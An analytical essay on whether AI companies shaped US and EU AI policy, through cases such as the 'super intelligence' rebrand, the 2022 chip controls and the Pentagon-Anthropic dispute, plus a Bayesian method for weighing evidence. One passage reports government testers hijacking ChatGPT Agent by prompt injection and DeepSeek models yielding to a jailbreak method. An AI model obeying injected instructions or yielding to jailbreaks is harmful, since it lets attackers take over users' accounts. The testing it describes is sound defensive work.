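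In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Researchers would need to search both company and official documents to find this recommendation and the fact that one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised Palantir's chief executive. His two roles make company influence possible, but the recommendation could also have come from other members or from the commission's years of work on Chinese technology.

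Energy Secretary Chris Wright was describing AI as a second Manhattan Project by February 2025, when he appeared with OpenAI president Greg Brockman at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Their joint appearance is weak evidence that the phrase came from OpenAI. Oak Ridge was built for the original Manhattan Project, and Wright ran the department that had inherited it, so he was probably more likely than any other American official to make the comparison without a company suggesting it.

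### Von der Leyen's forecast

A document that names an official's sources is much better evidence of company influence than a similar phrase. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She argued for a more flexible budget because nobody could predict what technology would require several years ahead.

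The Commission later had to answer a request, under EU rules on access to documents, for the evidence behind von der Leyen's forecast. It cited statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to a November 2025 open letter in which dozens of scientists asked her to retract the forecast. The scientists regarded those statements as marketing by people who stood to profit from them.

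A search for shared wording would not have found this connection. "Approach human reasoning" is not a company slogan, and Amodei usually writes about "powerful AI" and Altman about AGI. Von der Leyen's date matches Amodei's earliest estimate, but other people were also predicting rapid progress in 2025. The Commission's answer connects the speech with particular executives, so there is no need to guess. An official who had used Anthropic's phrase might have got it from anywhere and attached no importance to it.

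The answer is still not conclusive, because officials wrote it after the speech and may have looked for sources to support what von der Leyen said instead of recalling where it came from. An email or draft from before 20 May with the executives' statements attached would settle this. The answer is also not evidence that the companies asked her to say anything. The executives had made their forecasts to the public and investors as well as to governments, so they may have shaped her speech without trying to.

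The executives' forecasts probably changed what von der Leyen said about AI more than they changed the EU budget. The Commission had already called for a more flexible budget in February 2025, three months before the speech, and the war in Ukraine had given it a strong reason to do so. The forecast was an additional argument. To show that it changed the budget, a researcher would need to find a fund or sum that officials added because they expected human-level AI in 2026.

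### How "super intelligence" became official

AI companies were using "superintelligence" well before President Trump did. OpenAI formed a team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligent AI, and Meta named a research division after the term in 2025. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized the word in a 2014 book. Critics of the companies use it too, and in these circles it usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

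Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that AI was now "super intelligence". He said that American documents "and hopefully the world's" would use the new name, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

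On 29 September Trump signed the order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc. The order's stated reason, grander than Trump's, is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence".

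The order uses the companies' term "superintelligence" with a slightly different spelling and a much broader meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A government report could therefore count a spam filter as super intelligence, though OpenAI and Meta would not call it that. A text comparison would record a match despite the difference in meaning.

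Trump's stated reason for renaming AI doesn't involve what the companies mean by "superintelligence". After the White House lunch at which executives signed the safety accord, he called "artificial" a "fake word" and said it made the technology sound like a hoax. Both names he had offered his followers replaced "artificial" with a word of praise. If the companies had never used "superintelligence", he might have chosen "superior intelligence" or something similar. They probably supplied the word, at least indirectly, but there is less reason to think they made him want to rename AI.

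Leaders in both Washington and Silicon Valley had an interest in a more attractive name for AI. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described them as worried that public hostility to AI and data centres would hold the technology back. Huang had recently started calling data centres "superintelligence factories", and Lawler thought he appeared to be leading the rebranding effort. Mark Zuckerberg had used the word "superintelligence" for much longer. Both men had the opportunity to suggest the name to Trump. A message from one of them proposing it before 22 September would be strong evidence that he did, but none has become public.

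After Trump adopted the term "SI", executives started copying him. At the White House on 29 September, Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI". Huang made the same slip and promised, "I am going to get good at this." Representatives of some AI companies told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, while others doubted it would catch on elsewhere. One source compared this to oil executives saying "Gulf of America" after Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico. So if a company filing from after 22 September uses "SI", the company may have taken the term from the government.

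Officials' use of the term also became much weaker evidence of their views. Before the order, an official who talked about superintelligence had probably encountered ideas from the AI labs or their critics. Now an official may use the term because the president requires it. On 13 November, during a nationwide halt to air traffic, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might have caused the problem. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought he might have been joking. Mullin's answer is evidence of Trump's influence over his cabinet, but not of the companies' influence.

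Compliance has been uneven. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme for securing AI supply chains, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times on the same page, according to Giella. Six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about SI still have "AI" in their names. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that the new Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. He rejected the president's meaning in favour of one much closer to the companies'.

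When Trump adopted the name "super intelligence" in his UN speech, he also promised to encourage the technology and rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme" (CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026)). Several companies had wanted a different policy. Eleven days earlier, Amodei, Altman and Musk had supported slowing down. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which is the kind of oversight Trump rejected. OpenAI may have changed its mind since then.

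Meta and Nvidia had less to complain about, because a president who promised to encourage AI was closer to their positions. Trump had rejected a slowdown nine days earlier, so the new name can't have caused that decision, though it may have helped him win support for it.

The order could still affect policy through a task that attracted less attention than the name. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress passed a narrower definition, laws that now cover all AI might apply only to the most powerful systems, so companies would have good reason to care about the wording. Their dated proposals for that definition would be better evidence of influence than officials' use of "SI", however common.

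## What did governments conclude for themselves?

The evidence that American officials reached their own conclusions is strongest for decisions they made before frontier AI companies had much presence in Washington. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and OpenAI first lobbied Congress in late 2023. The Pentagon already had an AI strategy in 2018, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, at American chip makers' expense. But older technology companies already had close ties to officials, so the timing alone doesn't show that officials reasoned independently.

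### The Pentagon's 2018 strategy

Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defence secretary, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the public summary, the Department of Defense justified the strategy by saying that heavy Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. It also said that armed forces that failed to adopt AI would end up with outdated systems that could not defend the country. A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would help the services use AI for jobs such as analysing images and predicting equipment failures.

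The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* describes how the Pentagon was then trying to persuade technology companies to help it. Google employees had refused to support Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone imagery (National Security Institute, 2019), and Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Since the Pentagon had to persuade reluctant companies to work with it, it was probably not just repeating their sales pitch.

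However, the objections came from Google's staff, and its managers had wanted the work. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board since 2016. By January 2017 the board had recommended that the Pentagon set up a central organisation for AI, much like the centre it created the following year. Schmidt may therefore have influenced how the Pentagon organised its work on AI, even if officials came to worry about China and Russia on their own.

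### The October 2022 chip controls

The chip controls are better evidence of independence because they cost American companies money. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them in a speech three weeks earlier (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer and former Commerce official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

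The rules followed on 7 October and required licences to sell China advanced chips, supercomputer parts and many chipmaking machines. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips to develop advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rules could also apply to chips made abroad, because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*.

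Nvidia had told investors in August that an earlier licence requirement put about $400 million of its quarterly sales at risk. Lam Research, which makes chip-making machines, expected the October rules to cost it at least $2 billion in 2023. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2022) that the bans were much tougher than anything President Trump had imposed in his first term. ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks after the rules, so the excitement that later gave AI companies an audience in Washington can't have caused the rules.

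The Commerce Department consulted allies before issuing the rules but invited public comments only afterwards, so companies had no published draft to try to change. They may still have objected in private, and the rules do include a temporary licence to limit disruption to supply chains.

The technical details of the rules also left Nvidia a loophole. The rules covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and Nvidia was soon selling China a version that ran at 400. Officials closed the loophole a year later, so they probably had not left it as a favour. But only dated drafts could rule out that a company had suggested the threshold.

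### A commission with technology executives on it

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021, after the Pentagon strategy and before the chip controls. Schmidt was the chairman. The other members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's chief scientist and Google Cloud's head of AI, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Five of the 15 commissioners therefore held or had held senior posts at four large technology companies.

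Government officials nominated the members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's list of nominators consists mostly of senior members of Congress from both parties, and Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated the Google Cloud executive. But commissioners also had commercial interests in AI. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission.

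If the executives had controlled chip policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the 2022 rules should resemble the commission's advice. The table compares the rules and Sullivan's September speech with the commission's *Blueprint for Action*.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Government, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over China in chips | Two generations | As large as possible |
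| Sales of AI chips to China | Allowed if the seller certifies that the buyer will not use them for human rights abuses, with quarterly reports | Licence required for advanced chips |
| Machines for making chips | Refuse licences for advanced lithography machines, in step with the Netherlands and Japan | Licences required for a wider range of machines, before those two countries had agreed to match the rules |
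| Industry's views | Hear from expert advisers, including some from industry, before controls take effect | Public comments after the rules came out |

The government was harsher than the commission on every point. The commission had warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do substantial damage to the American chip industry. Sullivan also dropped the commission's goal of staying two generations ahead, in a speech at an event held by Schmidt's next organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The *Economy Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists Schmidt as the project's chair. The project had published its main report four days before the speech, so a full test would have to compare the speech with that report too.

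The commission may still have influenced the focus of the controls. It argued that restricting AI algorithms would be useless because they were widely available, but that restricting hardware could slow China down. The rules target hardware. Both documents also mention 16 nanometres, a label for a generation of chip technology, as a dividing line. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because many chip makers adopted a new type of transistor at about that point, making it a natural threshold.

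Technology companies probably had more influence over how much AI the government bought. A week before the commission published its report, Schmidt urged senators to adopt its recommendations and fund a national AI research network, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2021). Microsoft's president testified beside him. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the same four companies that had links to the commission. Few other American companies could have done the work, which makes the overlap less suspicious. But the four companies still stood to gain from government spending on AI, whereas the export controls could hurt American chip makers.

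### How the reasons had changed by October 2024

Sullivan gave another speech in October 2024 to present Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI. He repeated some of the reasons given in 2018 and 2022: rivals were trying to overtake the United States, China was using AI to repress its people, and the country with the best AI could still lose if its armed forces were slow to adopt it. The Pentagon had made this last argument before any company was selling a chatbot.

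Other reasons were new. Sullivan stressed how fast AI was changing and how uncertain its future was. He observed that private companies, not the government, were leading its development. He also called for testing the most advanced systems before release and for adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power to the grid.

Officials depended more on companies for information about these subjects, and Sullivan was open about his contact with them. He had met the chief executives of AI labs, scientists and civil society advocates. The AI Safety Institute was learning from AI firms "on a daily basis", and an upcoming policy on chip exports followed a year of discussions with allies and industry. The companies' contribution was most likely about electricity, because White House aides had met AI executives to discuss power for data centres only a month earlier.

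Yet Sullivan did not present the labs' forecasts as fact. Some experts had told him that AI would keep improving exponentially, and others that progress had slowed or soon would, so he concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range of outcomes. The labs may have persuaded Sullivan to take the more dramatic forecast seriously, but he seems to have weighed it against other advice.

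### Signs of independent reasoning

Timing is the easiest sign to check, because lobbying can't have caused a government plan that came before it. But the plan has to predate contact with every company that wanted the policy, not just the company under investigation. The 2018 strategy came out before Anthropic was founded but after Schmidt began working at the Pentagon.

A decision that costs a company money is evidence against that company's influence, but a rival may have wanted it. Trump's refusal to slow AI development in September 2026 went against Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but suited Meta. The October 2022 export controls look more independent of company influence because no frontier developer is known to have campaigned for them.

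Officials also need a source of information other than the company, which can choose what to reveal.

A government may have independent information without using it. Officials may commission a thorough assessment and then decide for political reasons, or adopt a company's proposal because it is already written. To show that the information influenced a decision, a researcher needs a record that connects the two.

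### What officials can learn without the companies

Some of the information behind American policy did not need to come from American companies. When the Commerce Department explained the 2022 controls, an official said that China sought to become a world leader in AI by 2030. China had announced that goal in a 2017 plan. American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in their March 2025 annual threat assessment, which described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

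Published intelligence assessments contain conclusions but little of the evidence for them, so outsiders can't check whether an agency learned something from an intercepted message or from a company reporting an attack on its systems. An assessment is therefore good evidence that officials had a reason to act, but weaker evidence that they arrived at that reason independently of companies.

Governments have also started to test AI models. Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023. In 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and act through a user's accounts. OpenAI had built in protections against outsiders taking control of it, but the testers found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that makes an AI system follow an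 attacker's instructions. Their attack worked about half the time and let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The testers had corrected OpenAI's view of its own product, but OpenAI had invited them to test it, and much of what the public knows about the result comes from OpenAI. Neither country's institute can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies promised to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that the British institute was struggling to get that access from most of them.

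In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI did not need permission to run the tests, because the Chinese company lets anyone download its models. The government can therefore reach independent conclusions more easily about open models than about the closed American ones whose developers do much of the lobbying. CAISI's choice of what to test may also reflect policy, since the AI Action Plan had just told it to examine Chinese models.

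Buying a model gives the government more leverage. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new Claude model before the department used it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had also vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. Officials made surprisingly little use of this knowledge when they turned against Anthropic.

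### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions on military use by allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those bans too, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

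Trump and Hegseth responded with four measures. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that its two designations as a supply chain risk rest on separate laws. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the designations.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | 27 February | A San Francisco judge blocks it on 27 August |
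| Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with Anthropic | 27 February | The same judge blocks it |
| Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under a military procurement law | 3 March | The same judge strikes it down |
| Hegseth makes a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Early March | An appeals court in Washington upholds it, 2–1, on 25 September |

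The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

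The government went ahead with the designation despite opposition from Anthropic and other parts of the industry, which is strong evidence against the idea that leading AI companies control national security policy. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

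One rival, OpenAI, did benefit, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow any lawful use, and the department had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier, so the demand predates OpenAI's deal and applied to OpenAI too. Competition mattered in another way. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and without them he might have had to compromise.

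The Pentagon acted independently of Anthropic's wishes, but the courts disagreed about how well it reasoned. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had back-door access, and Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon deployed it. The record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own testing would miss a problem.

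Lin also found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism.

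The appeals court majority thought that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This argument holds even without a back door, because a company could train its restrictions into the next model.

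Anthropic's efforts may have made the outcome worse. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. If Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms quietly, it might have lost only its contract. In that case, its public advocacy changed policy, but in the opposite direction from the one it wanted. A company's defeat therefore doesn't prove that its efforts made no difference.

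The government also continued to want Anthropic's technology, which gave the company some bargaining power that did not come from lobbying. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to news reports.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Most decisions leave a mixture of evidence for and against company influence. Bayes' rule offers a way to combine it. Suppose a company lobbied for a new rule and the government adopted it. An investigator starts with even odds that the lobbying changed the decision and then finds three pieces of evidence:

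- The company met the responsible officials in the month before the decision.
- The rule contains one of the company's distinctive phrases.
- A government plan had proposed the same measure before the company first raised it.

The table shows how likely each would be under the two hypotheses, and how the resulting ratio changes the odds.

| Evidence | If lobbying changed the decision | If it did not | Ratio | Odds after this evidence | Probability that lobbying changed the decision |
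|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| Meeting | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Matching phrase | 30% | 10% | 3 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Earlier government plan | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 0.75 | 43% |

The meeting and the phrase make influence look very likely, but the earlier plan lowers the probability of influence to slightly below its starting value. An investigator who hadn't looked for a plan would have been much too confident of influence.

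The starting odds and all six probabilities are assumptions, though data could replace some of them. For example, if the company met the same officials in 60 per cent of the months when those officials had no relevant decision to make, that would support the 60 per cent figure for the meeting.

The calculation also wrongly treats the meeting and the phrase as independent. Officials may have picked up the phrase at the meeting even if the lobbying did not change their decision. The investigator therefore has to estimate how likely the phrase is given that the meeting took place. Suppose the probability is 32 per cent if the lobbying changed the decision and 16 per cent if it did not. These figures are compatible with the 30 and 10 per cent in the table if officials who had no meeting rarely use the phrase. The ratio for the phrase then falls from 3 to 2, so the final odds are 1.5 × 2 × 1/6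 = 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent.

Counting the same evidence more than once can do more damage than this. If three newspapers report one meeting and the investigator treats the reports as three pieces of evidence, the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. The probability is then 77 per cent, instead of the 60 per cent it would be if the meeting were counted once.

If the phrase already appeared in the government's plan, the company may have copied it, so the match is no longer evidence of lobbying. The match's likelihood ratio becomes about 1, which leaves odds of 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.25, or a probability of 20 per cent.

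The investigator could also be wrong about when the lobbying began. If the company had spoken to officials before they wrote the plan, the plan might be a result of the lobbying. The probability of such a plan if the lobbying mattered could then rise from 10 to 40 per cent. With the corrected ratio of 2 for the phrase, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × 40/60 = 2, and the probability that the lobbying mattered doubles from 33 to 67 per cent. Schmidt's earlier advice raises this possibility for the 2018 Pentagon strategy.

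Even odds are convenient but favour the lobbying hypothesis, since research on other industries found that lobbying seldom changes the result. If the investigator starts at 10 per cent (odds of one to nine), the corrected evidence from the first example leaves a probability of about 5 per cent. Two people who agree about every document can therefore still disagree about whether the company mattered, so they should state their starting odds before arguing about the evidence.
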